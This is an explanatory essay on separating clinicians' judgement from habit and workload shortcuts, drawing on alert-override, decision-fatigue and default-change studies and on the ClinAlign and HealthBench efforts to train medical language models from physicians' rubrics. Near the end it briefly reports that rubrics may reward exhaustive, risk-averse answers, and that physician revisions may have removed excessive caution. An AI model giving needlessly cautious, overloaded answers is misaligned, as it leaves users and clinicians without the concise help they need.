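Older research on medication alerts helps show how much judgement goes into overrides. These alerts warn prescribers about problems such as allergies, high doses and drugs that interact. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians then read the charts and judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

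The share of overrides that reviewers approved depended heavily on the type of alert. It ranged from 83% to 100% for allergy alerts, 0% to 84% for drug interaction alerts, and 12% to 88% for kidney-related warnings. These figures come from the review's table of results, and the ranges in its abstract differ somewhat. A developer who treated every override as an expert correction would be mostly right for allergy alerts but could be badly wrong for kidney-related warnings.

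Frequent overriding isn't a reliable sign of poor judgement either. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and 68% were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

Physicians' overrides can be dangerous to learn from even when nearly all of them are appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 382 cases from an emergency department in Seoul, covering 20 alerts chosen because physicians often overrode them. Only 28 cases were clinically relevant. The physicians responded appropriately 92% of the time, mostly by ignoring irrelevant warnings, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones. Software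 that learned to withhold whatever physicians override would be much less annoying, but it would also withhold warnings that mattered. Giving more weight to skilled physicians might not help, because they can also get used to dismissing alerts.

Acceptances in the same data were even less reliable. The computer log listed 182 of the alerts as accepted because the physician had changed or removed the order. When the researchers read the charts, they found that many physicians had reordered the drug for the same patient within 48 hours. Their totals imply that about 155 of the 182 (85%) were overrides.

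The reviewers' judgements are also a proxy. Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa (unrelated to the $\kappa$ for capability), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.79 and 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, but only 0.28 for the physicians' responses in Seoul. It tends to be low when nearly every case gets the same answer, as happened in Seoul. Physicians there also weren't asked for a reason, so the reviewers had less information.

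Even high agreement between reviewers shows only that their reviews are reliable, not that they are valid. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.93 on 300 overrides, but both applied the same criteria. Still, reviewers have information that a model trained on the override alone lacks. One of the most common reasons prescribers give is "will monitor", and a reviewer can check the chart to see whether anyone did.

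### Time in the audit log

Time-stamped entries in audit logs could provide some of the missing detail about how a clinician reached a decision. Record systems generate these entries as a by-product of running the software, and researchers now use them to study clinicians' effort, patients' outcomes and teamwork.

A log entry belongs to several sequences at once. When a physician opens a potassium result, the action is part of her working day, the patient's illness, the care team's activity and a routine such as checking blood tests before renewing a prescription. A model trained only on the physician's day, for example, would miss that a nurse had opened the same result five minutes earlier and phoned her about it.

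Time is one of the hardest things to interpret in a log, though it is also the most tempting to use. Suppose the physician opens the chart of the man with sinus pain at 5:42 on Friday evening, looks at his past prescriptions at 5:43 and signs the antibiotic order at 5:51. She may have spent those eight minutes discussing with him whether to wait, or looking for a misfiled allergy record. Or a nurse may have called her away to a patient with chest pain. The log would show that interruption if she opened the other patient's chart at 5:45, but not if she went to the patient without opening it.

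Short order times are just as ambiguous. A physician who signs an order within 20 seconds may be rushing or may have known the patient for ten years. A developer who gave more weight to orders that took longer would favour those from careful physicians, but also those delayed by confusing software or frequent interruptions.

Activity logs are more useful for showing what a clinician didn't look at. If she overrides a warning about a patient's kidneys and nobody has opened his latest kidney results, she probably didn't base the decision on them, unless a colleague told her the results. A developer could send such overrides to a reviewer before training on them. But the same check could wrongly flag a decision by a physician who learned about a patient's eye infection from the patient and not from the chart.

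## How to tell judgement from habit and workload shortcuts

Judgement, habit and workload shortcuts can all lead a physician to order the same antibiotic, but they differ in what would have changed the order. If she used judgement, she would have decided differently had the patient been less ill or wanted to avoid the drug. If she prescribed from habit, hardly anything about the patient would have changed her decision. If she took a shortcut, she would not have prescribed the antibiotic to the same patient had she been less busy.

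| What changes | Judgement | Habit | Workload shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's illness or wishes | The action changes | The action stays the same | The action may stay the same |
| The clinician's workload | The action stays the same | The action stays the same | The action changes |
| The option that the software preselects | The action stays the same | The action often changes | The action often changes |

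Real decisions usually mix judgement, habit and workload shortcuts. A physician may judge that a patient is a borderline case and then decide based on how full the waiting room is. Researchers cannot rerun a visit with the waiting room empty, so they have to compare groups of similar visits or check decisions against what later happened to the patients.

### Changing the workload

The most direct test compares what clinicians do when they are busy and when they aren't. If the patients are alike, the difference comes from the workload. The comparison of paid nurses' unhurried replies with replies that clinicians sent during a working day was a rough version of this test.

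In 2014 Jeffrey Linder and colleagues compared antibiotic prescribing by hour of shift across 21,867 primary care visits for respiratory infections, 44% of which ended in an antibiotic prescription. Fox News reported that doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe one in the fourth hour than in the first. That figure probably refers to odds, since the study's statistical method produces odds ratios. If 42% of patients got an antibiotic in the first hour, 26% higher odds would mean about 48% did in the fourth.

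Prescribing rose both for infections that sometimes need an antibiotic, such as sinusitis, and for those that never do, such as influenza. The second rise is more telling, because even sicker patients would not justify it. However, a doctor can choose a diagnosis to fit the prescription, so even these categories are not entirely reliable. Shifts ran from 8 am to noon and from 1 pm to 5 pm, and many doctors worked only one of them. The fourth hour of a shift could therefore fall before lunch or at the end of the afternoon, so the rise is less likely to merely reflect which patients come late in the day.

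Neprash and Barnett (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, studied 678,319 appointments with 5,603 American primary care physicians. All the patients had a new painful condition and no opioid prescription in the past year. They compared each physician's later appointments with their earlier ones, so a physician who prescribes opioids freely all day would not distort the result. Physicians prescribed an opioid in 4.0% of their first three appointments of the day and 5.3% of their 19th to 21st.

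Physicians also prescribed more when they were running late. They prescribed in 4.4% of appointments that started less than ten minutes late and 5.2% of those that started at least an hour late. The analysis adjusted for the hour of the day. Lateness is the better measure of pressure because earlier patients usually cause the delay, not the current one.

Prescriptions for anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen hardly changed over the day, and neither did referrals for physical therapy. If later patients had needed more treatment, these should have risen too. But patients in severe pain might need an opioid instead of ibuprofen, so the comparison doesn't rule out a difference in need. Of the patients in the 13th to 21st appointments, 37% had no chronic conditions, compared with 30% in the first six. Neprash and Barnett adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

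Other studies of timing give a confusing picture:

- *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* found no trend over the day in antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections, though emergency referrals rose towards the end of the day. Physicians also granted the most sick leave in the morning, perhaps because people who feel too ill to work come first thing.
- In *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, only a minority of 20 physicians showed significant effects, and the group tended to order fewer tests in the last hour than in the first.
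- *The association between primary care appointment lengths and opioid prescribing* found that patients with acute pain and no earlier opioid use were less likely to get an opioid in a 15-minute appointment than in one of 30 minutes or more. A clinic may book short appointments for simple problems, so this isn't strong evidence that haste reduces prescribing, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from a shortcut.

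Researchers have used fatigue to explain why doctors do more of some things and less of others. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers seldom predicted the direction of the effect but found it easy to explain afterwards. To avoid this, Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data from 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line.

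Nurses on the line use a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap in the early afternoon, and calls go to whoever is free, so both shifts answer calls from the same pool of patients. During the overlap, morning nurses had been working for 6.5 hours on average and afternoon nurses for 0.6 hours. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks.

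The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher ratings and to fall back on a "personal default", the rating that a nurse gives most often for that kind of complaint. The second prediction directly tested whether fatigue makes people rely on habit. Neither prediction held. For every main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. Yet in an earlier batch of calls, the researchers had found that time of day alone produced a pattern that could easily be mistaken for fatigue, because different people call at different times.

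This study is better designed than most of the research that found an effect, and it makes explanations that simply borrow the idea of tiredness look weak. It is weaker evidence about shortage of time. A nurse at the end of her shift was more tired than her colleague but shared the same queue of callers, whereas the physicians who were an hour late had people waiting for them in particular. Telephone nurses also can't end a difficult conversation by prescribing a drug.

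A clinic could use data it already has to tell judgement from workload shortcuts. When a doctor calls in sick, her colleagues take on some of her appointments and their workload jumps, but the patients they had already booked stay the same. If those patients get more antibiotics than usual, the extra work is a more plausible cause than a difference in the patients.

### The 50 extra prescriptions

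Suppose a developer has matched patients with sinus pain well enough to compare visits early and late in the day, and finds that physicians prescribe an antibiotic in 40% of the early visits and 50% of the late ones. In 500 late visits, they write 250 prescriptions, about 50 more than the 200 they would have written at the early rate.

The 50 excess prescriptions look the same in the records as the other 200, so each of the 250 has a one in five chance of being excess. The figure of 50 is also a net figure. Physicians in a hurry might have written 70 extra prescriptions and left out 20 that they would have written with more time, and the total would still be 250.

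The test can be used to correct the overall prescribing rate, but it doesn't identify which prescriptions were excess. If the developer picks 50 of the late prescriptions at random and relabels those visits as "no antibiotic", the rate falls to 40%, as it should. But on average only ten of those 50 were excess, so 40 excess prescriptions remain and 40 that the physician would have written anyway have been removed. If 50 records originally differed from the unhurried decision, 80 now do.

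For some purposes a rate is enough. The developer could include the hour of the visit in the model's input during training, then always set it to "early" when the model is in use. The model would recommend an antibiotic for about 40% of these patients at any time of day. This removes only the effect of workload. If half of the early prescriptions come from habit, the model will still learn that habit, because habit doesn't vary with the time of day.

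An overall rate won't help someone grade individual physicians, choose which edits to train on or reward a model case by case. Neprash and Barnett's opioid study has the same limit on a larger scale. They calculate that physicians would have written 4,459 fewer opioid prescriptions, about 14% of all those in the sample, if they had kept to the rate of their first three appointments all day, but no one could identify which prescriptions those were.

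### Changing the default

Habit needs a different test, since it is the same on quiet and busy days. Many orders come from order sets, which are prepared lists with some boxes ticked and quantities filled in by default. One option is for a hospital to change these defaults and see whether orders change too. If they change the next day but the mix of patients doesn't, the old orders can't have depended much on the patients.

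Alexander Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied a health system that lowered the default number of opioid tablets after surgery from 30 to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 tablets to 20. No new evidence about pain had appeared between the two periods, so many of the earlier prescriptions for 30 tablets probably reflected the default more than the patient's needs. But surgeons didn't simply accept the new default, or the median would have been 12. They may have adjusted the prescription to the operation, or settled on a number between the old default and the new one.

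Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2016) report a larger shift, from 75% to 98% generic prescriptions, after a health system made generic drugs the default and required physicians to tick a box for the branded version. This change is weak evidence of bad habits, because a generic drug is usually equivalent to the branded one, and a physician with no reason to prefer either may sensibly accept the default.

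A default can change what clinicians order because they act out of habit, have no preference between the options, or lack the time to change the entry. Some may also follow it because they read it as the hospital's advice. A researcher could separate habit from haste by checking whether the default has a stronger effect in busy hours. If surgeons accept it 60% of the time whether or not they are behind schedule, haste is an unlikely explanation.

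Changing a default can also help distinguish judgement from habit among clinicians who override it. Someone who unticks a preselected box has at least noticed it. If a physician keeps adding an antibiotic for certain patients after the hospital has removed it from the order set, those orders are more likely to reflect judgement than the ones she made when it was preselected. They could still reflect an old habit, so the developer should check whether the patients who receive it have anything in common.

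### Looking for knowledge that the data lack

The man who told his physician about an earlier eye infection had a good reason for his antibiotic, but the reason isn't in his chart. A single record can't show this kind of knowledge, but records from many patients should, because physicians who know something relevant will treat patients with identical records differently, and those differences in treatment will correlate with the patients' later outcomes.

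Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They used data on 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, but leaves out others that a physician might ask about, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

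The researchers counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days. They then asked whether the physician's decision $\hat{Y}$ carried any information about the outcome $Y$ beyond the nine facts $X$. If it didn't, the following would hold:

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

In words, for patients with the same nine facts, the decision and the outcome are independent. The procedure tests this as follows:

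1. Pair up patients who match on all nine facts, or as nearly as possible.
2. Count the physicians' mistakes, which are patients they admitted who had no adverse outcome and patients they sent home who did.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it comes up heads, swap the two patients' admission decisions but leave their outcomes alone. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the coin-tossing 1,000 times.
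5. See how often the shuffled decisions contain as few mistakes as the real ones.

If physicians knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, it would not matter which of two patients with the same facts they admitted, and the shuffled decisions would do as well as the real ones about half the time.

Swapping the two decisions in a pair changes the number of mistakes only if the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. Of the 1,000 exactly matched pairs, 44 met both conditions. In 42 of those, the physicians had admitted the patient who went on to have the adverse outcome. If coin tosses had decided which patient to admit, a split at least that favourable would happen about once in 18 billion tries.

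The result is more surprising because the physicians were not very accurate. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and they were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. So a developer can't tell whether clinicians have private knowledge by checking whether they beat an algorithm. They may know a great deal that the algorithm lacks and still make less accurate decisions because they admit nearly everyone.

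Admission can itself affect the outcome, though, because only a patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure there. If physicians admitted one of two identical patients at random, that patient might be more likely to have the procedure just because he was admitted, and this would look like insight in the test. Alur and colleagues argue that the effect should be small because a different specialist decides on the procedure, and patients who go home and return are counted too. They also list as a limitation that their method ignores decisions that affect the outcome.

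This makes the test hard to use for sinus pain, because an antibiotic is supposed to affect the outcome. If physicians gave the drug to exactly the patients who needed it and it worked, those patients would recover as well as everyone else, and the test would not detect the physicians' knowledge even though their judgement had been perfect.

The method also works best with a short list of facts. Nearly everyone in the study could be matched with another patient on nine simple measures, but nobody could be matched on an entire medical record. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Shah and Raghavan, 2024) instead groups patients whom no feasible algorithm could tell apart, whether or not their records are identical. This is closer to what a developer needs, because some of what the physicians seem to know beyond the risk score may be in parts of the chart that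 the score doesn't use. If so, the remedy is to give the model those parts.

A clear positive result shows that physicians as a group used information beyond the nine facts. It can't show that any particular admission was based on such information, or that physicians reflected on their decisions. A physician who automatically admits anyone on blood thinners would pass the test even if she hasn't reconsidered that practice in years.

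### Checking decisions against outcomes

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022) looked for avoidable mistakes in emergency physicians' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. (The link between fatigue in doctors' notes and worse decisions is based on the yield of the same tests.) They trained an algorithm to predict, from what was on record at the time, how likely a test was to find a problem, then looked at the patients for whom physicians and the algorithm disagreed.

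When a physician and an algorithm disagree, the physician may have known better. Imagine 100 patients whom the algorithm rates at a 2% risk of a heart attack but whom physicians tested anyway. If the physicians had seen something worrying that nobody recorded, perhaps ten of the tests would find a heart attack. If only two do, whatever prompted the tests didn't help physicians pick out patients at higher risk. Similarly, if physicians had good reason not to test patients whom the algorithm rates as high-risk, those patients should do well in the following weeks.

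Both checks found errors in the physicians' testing decisions. Physicians tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and they left untested many who were predictably at high risk, some of whom went on to have heart attacks or die. A further check compared patients seen on different shifts, since physicians on some shifts test more readily than those on others and patients don't choose their shift. Those comparisons supported the same conclusion.

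Payment for tests would push physicians to order more of them for all patients, so it can't easily explain why the same hospital tests both too much and too little. Neither can time pressure, if it pushes in only one direction. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that physicians use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain, which sounds more like habit than a response to time pressure.

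This doesn't contradict the result on gut bleeding. The same physician may have useful knowledge that the data lack and also misuse the information they contain.

This approach needs an outcome that shows fairly soon whether the decision was right. It suits heart attacks but not sinus pain, since most patients with sinus pain recover with or without antibiotics, and the harm from antibiotic resistance falls on other people years later. Even with heart attacks, a physician may rightly decide not to test a frail man because he could not survive the operation that would follow, or because he has told her he wouldn't want it. Unless researchers can find and exclude such patients, they will count these decisions as oversights.

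### Separating skill from caution

A physician who orders more treatment than her colleagues may be more cautious, or she may be worse at telling who needs it. Because only caution is a value, developers who want to learn physicians' values should distinguish between the two.

If three radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays, and patients go to whoever is free, each radiologist gets about the same number of patients with pneumonia, say 50.

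| | Diagnoses pneumonia | Correct diagnoses | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Amin | 80 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Dr Berg | 120 | 46 | 4 | 74 |
| Dr Costa | 120 | 35 | 15 | 85 |

Dr Berg may be as skilled as Dr Amin but more afraid of missing a case. She diagnoses more often and accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. Dr Costa also diagnoses more often than Dr Amin, but he misses more cases. Caution can't explain that, so he is worse at reading X-rays.

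Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found that among radiologists treating American veterans, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often, on average. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer cases. The researchers estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. In their model, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense for less skilled ones to diagnose pneumonia more often. A radiologist who diagnoses it often might therefore do so less if she became better at reading X-rays, even if her values stayed the same.

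*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* makes a related distinction in diagnostic imaging between how much a doctor's patients stand to benefit from a scan and how inclined the doctor is to order scans in general.

These methods reveal more than orders alone, which could not distinguish Dr Shah, who favours antibiotics, from Dr Lund, who prescribes them under pressure. The extra information comes from outcomes and from the near-random assignment of patients to doctors. Both can be hard to get, because patients often choose their family doctor and a missed pneumonia appears in the data only if someone diagnoses it later. Even with good data, Chan and colleagues claim only that skill and preference "may be partially identified", and the exact split between them depends on their model of how radiologists decide.

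"Preference" in such a model includes anything else that moves the threshold for a diagnosis. A radiologist who diagnoses freely because his old department did, or because he doesn't have four minutes for a careful second look, will appear cautious. To look for an effect of workload, a researcher could estimate the threshold separately for busy and quiet shifts.

### Shortcuts, habits and exceptions worth keeping

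Judgement can lead to bad decisions and habit or workload shortcuts to good ones, so a developer who kept only the decisions based on judgement would throw out some of the best in her data.

Workload can be a legitimate reason to take a shortcut. In *General practitioners' perspectives on treatment decisions and interprofessional care for women*, a study of treatment for urinary infections, one GP said that giving an antibiotic is sometimes "much easier, much faster" than explaining the alternatives. The GP's example was an emergency practice with one patient in anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, and three more with cuts that needed attention. Spending 20 minutes discussing antibiotics in that situation would be a serious mistake. The quick prescription is a shortcut, and any test based on workload would classify it as one, but it is also sound triage that the GP could defend.

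The developer should still not train a model to copy the prescription. Other patients' urgent needs justified it, and a model that drafts advice has no other patients waiting. She can learn from the case that the GP had no time to explain the alternatives. Software might explain them to the patient while the GP deals with the emergency.

Several GPs in the same study said that before a weekend or public holiday they give some patients a backup prescription, to use only if the symptoms don't improve. Their initial decision about treatment may be the same as on a Monday. But a backup prescription can look like any other in a table of orders, so some of the excess on a Friday evening may be antibiotics that the physician told the patient not to take yet.

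Habits can also contain good rules. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information, and often cites an example from a Michigan hospital. In the 1990s, Lee Green and David Mehr found that doctors there were sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. A rule with at most three yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the patient's heart tracing showed a particular change, sorted patients better than either the doctors or a more elaborate formula.

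Ignoring information can improve a decision because a complicated rule fitted to a limited number of cases picks up coincidences along with real patterns. A clinician who has seen 200 such patients may do better with three good questions than with 30 weak ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's criticism that physicians think too simply about much the same illness doesn't necessarily contradict this, because their algorithm learned from many thousands of patients and so was less likely to pick up coincidences. A simple rule can also be a bad one, such as giving too much weight to chest pain, even if it is quick and easy to remember.

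Whether an action is automatic therefore doesn't determine whether a model should learn it. A physician who follows the three questions without thinking is still responding to the patient, within limits, and her decisions would pass some tests for judgement. A physician who asks about penicillin allergy before prescribing ibuprofen is acting from pure habit, since the answer doesn't affect the prescription, but the question takes only five seconds and the answer might help the next doctor. Developers should worry about habits whose original reason no longer applies, such as prescribing straight away for severe sinusitis because an old guideline recommended it.

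The third difficulty is that some exceptions are justified. In 1954, Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts very accurately whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, despite its excellent record, because it doesn't account for broken legs. The man with the earlier eye infection and the violinist who should avoid a cancer drug that could numb her fingers are both broken-leg cases.

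Meehl did not mean this as a general licence to overrule formulas. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, sometimes mistaking ordinary cases for exceptional ones, and end up less accurate than if they had always followed the formula.

Suppose that in 1,000 visits for sinus pain a guideline recommends waiting, but physicians prescribe an antibiotic in 75 of them because they think the patient is an exception. They are right about 15 and wrong about 60. A developer who removes all 75 from her data as errors loses the 15 decisions that best show judgement. Keeping them all would leave 60 wrong decisions in the data. Outcomes could help if she had data from many thousands of visits and the complications were serious enough to count. But she will learn nothing from the outcomes of 15 patients, most of whom would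 have recovered anyway, so she will have to ask the physicians.

### Asking clinicians for their reasons

Physicians can supply facts that no statistical test can recover. For example, a physician might explain a prescription by saying, "He was in hospital with an infected eye socket last winter," which someone can check with the patient or the hospital. Physicians may also admit to things that the record doesn't show, as the GP did about urinary infections. Such admissions are fairly credible because they don't flatter the physician.

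Reasons that flatter the person giving them deserve less trust. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face they found more attractive, and then used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many sincerely explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected. People are good at producing reasons that fit a choice, and this may feel no different from remembering a real reason.

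When software prompts a physician to justify an antibiotic, she can type "Patient appeared unwell" in two seconds. The phrase fits nearly any visit, and she may sincerely believe it by the time she types it. If she must enter a reason before she can sign the order, the requirement adds to her workload and gives her a motive to find the shortest phrase the software accepts.

Some ways of asking are better than others. It helps to ask on the same day, before anyone knows how the patient fared, and to ask for a fact about the patient instead of a justification. "What did you know about him that isn't in the chart?" has "nothing" as a respectable answer, whereas "Why did you prescribe this?" invites a defence. A developer could even borrow the conjuring trick. In a review session, she could include a few orders that the physician never made and see whether he defends those as fluently as his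 own. (She would have to tell the physicians beforehand that some of the cases might be altered, which would make them more alert than usual.)

The best way to check a stated reason is to treat it as a prediction about the physician's other decisions. If a physician says she prescribed antibiotics for sinus pain because the patient had a fever, she should prescribe them more often to her other sinus pain patients when they have a fever. If the rate is 58% with a fever and 57% without, fever is probably not what drives her decisions, even if she is sincere. If the rates are 80% and 30%, she is responding to fever as she says, and the next question is whether a fever is a good reason to prescribe.

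## Physicians' rankings and rubrics as a proxy

Besides using the notes, edits and orders that care produces, developers can pay physicians to compare a model's answers or set the criteria for scoring them. A physician doing this has no patients waiting and no insurer to satisfy, so her judgements should be closer than those records to the values she would endorse on reflection. But she is judging text about someone she will never meet, and she won't find out whether the advice helped.

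### How ClinAlign collected physicians' judgements

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, describe a full attempt to train a medical model this way. Most of them work at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They built their training data in five steps:

1. They pooled 103,575 questions that people had put to chatbots. Each came with two competing answers and a label, mostly from ordinary users, showing which answer was better. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical questions.
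2. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question, and the majority choice became the consensus.
3. GPT-5.1 read the question, both answers and the consensus choice, then drafted 7 to 20 checkable criteria.
4. One physician marked criteria that were wrong, unclear or missing, and a second physician checked the changes. If the two disagreed, they revised the rubric again. They settled 75% of the rubrics in one round and needed at most three.
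5. GPT-5.1 rewrote each approved rubric in a standard format.

All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Two physicians picked at random would therefore agree about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448/3). Some of that agreement is luck, which kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If physicians choose each of two answers equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.40. Lyu and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.47, which they call moderate. Their kappa may be higher than 0.40 because physicians could also call a tie, which would make chance agreement less likely.

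The physicians matched the original labels 60% to 64% of the time, so they were only somewhat more likely to agree with each other than with a lay user. Lay users surely miss errors that physicians would catch, such as a wrong dose. But someone who asks a question knows what she wanted from the answer. If good care has to fit the patient's aims, her preference provides evidence about good care that a physician's may not.

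Taking the majority view also hides how easily some of these verdicts could have gone the other way. Suppose two-thirds of all physicians would prefer answer A. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of three would still choose B about 26% of the time. The training data would then record B as the physicians' consensus, with a rubric explaining why it was better.

### What the physicians' revisions added

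Lyu and colleagues first tried plain imitation, using HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring rubrics. They had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 answers designed to satisfy the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on those answers. Qwen3-4B's score on the 3,000 questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement. The model seems to have memorised what particular rubrics required.

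The next experiment used rubrics as a reward. The same small model wrote eight answers to each of the 7,034 questions, another model scored them against the rubric, and training reinforced the higher-scoring answers. The improvement did carry over to new questions. However, the comparison with imitation is confounded because the rubric method also used more than twice as many questions.

The table gives scores out of 100. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and the safety and ethics questions come from a separate Chinese benchmark.

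| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |

The unrevised drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained on HealthBench Hard. Physicians' revisions mattered more on the full benchmark, where they added 4.1 of the 10.4 points. Lyu and colleagues also credit the revisions with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety score was higher with the unrevised drafts. Perhaps the physicians removed some excessive caution, or the difference is chance variation between training runs. Physicians also influenced the drafts, since GPT-5.1 was told which answer they had preferred.

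### Five minutes per question

Physicians paid to rate answers evidently face time pressure too. In Lyu and colleagues' study, 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. Lyu and colleagues don't say exactly which tasks the hours cover. If they cover the three original choices as well as two reviews per round, over an average of 1.34 rounds, physicians spent just under a minute on each task. If they cover only the reviews, physicians had about two minutes for each one to read a question, two answers and up to 20 criteria.

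A physician with two minutes will probably accept most of a plausible draft. Missing criteria are harder for her to catch than bad ones because she has to think of them herself, as clinicians do when they check drafted messages. If GPT-5.1 seldom considers whether a patient can afford a drug, physicians may seldom add that criterion, and the same gap will recur in thousands of rubrics. Physicians' approval is then good evidence that the criteria are acceptable but weak evidence that physicians would have chosen the same ones.

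The drafts also give reasons for choices that physicians didn't explain. A physician might have preferred an answer because it got the diagnosis right, then approved a criterion about explaining side effects because it sounded sensible. In the experiment with swapped photographs, people defended choices they had never made, so a physician's agreement with a stated reason doesn't show that it was behind the original choice.

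A developer could measure how much the model's drafts influence the rubrics by asking some physicians to write criteria before seeing a draft. If half of their criteria are missing from the rubrics that other physicians approved for the same questions, the model's drafts are determining much of what counts as a good answer.

Lyu and colleagues then reduced physicians' part in the process. They grouped recurring criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. Under one principle, if a serious question cannot be settled without an examination or a test, the answer must say so and avoid a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 then turned the relevant principles into rubrics for new questions, with no physician writing them.

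Rubrics made from principles worked about as well as the physician-revised ones on the same questions. Adding 16,872 new questions raised the small model's score on HealthBench Hard to 27.2%. This is an efficient way to apply physicians' general advice to more questions, but principles made from recurring criteria will tend to lose the exceptions. For example, a criterion about numb fingers matters to a violinist with colon cancer but is unlikely to recur often enough to become a principle.

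### HealthBench and later benchmarks

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, every criterion has a positive or negative point value. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the rubric, and the answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible points.

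The sinus pain rubric gives three points for asking about duration and five for the warning signs, and deducts four for promising that an antibiotic will help. An answer that does all three gets four points out of eight, or 50%. An answer that only asks about duration gets 38%, although it contains no false promise. Physicians may agree with every criterion and still disagree with that ranking, because it depends on how many points each criterion carries.

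Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looked for features that predict these disagreements and found that about 82% of the variation was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement doubled when a case lacked information that someone could have obtained by asking. If physicians disagree on 20% of other verdicts, they would disagree on 33% of these. A likely reason is that raters cannot ask, so each has to guess the missing information and may picture a different patient.

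Some newer benchmarks change what earns a good score. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' professional queries and adjusts scores for answer length. It also describes PhysicianBench, in which a model retrieves information and carries out tasks in a simulated health record. The model succeeds on a case only if it passes every check, so good communication cannot make up for an incorrect medical order.

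The length adjustment addresses a problem with the original HealthBench rubrics, which Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe as rewarding exhaustive, risk-averse answers. Such answers may suit a chatbot that has only one chance to advise someone, but they suit a tool that assists physicians less well.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much a rubric can demand. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded their answers. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. The 11 language models tested met between 40% and 52% across the whole benchmark, even though the AI judge that graded them was stricter than physicians.

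One explanation is that the models gave better advice than the physicians. Another is that physicians list everything an answer could usefully contain when they write a rubric, but include only what seems worth saying when they answer a patient. Both are probably partly true. A physician who tells a man with sinus pain three things he will remember may help him more than one who tells him 15, but she scores lower on this kind of rubric.

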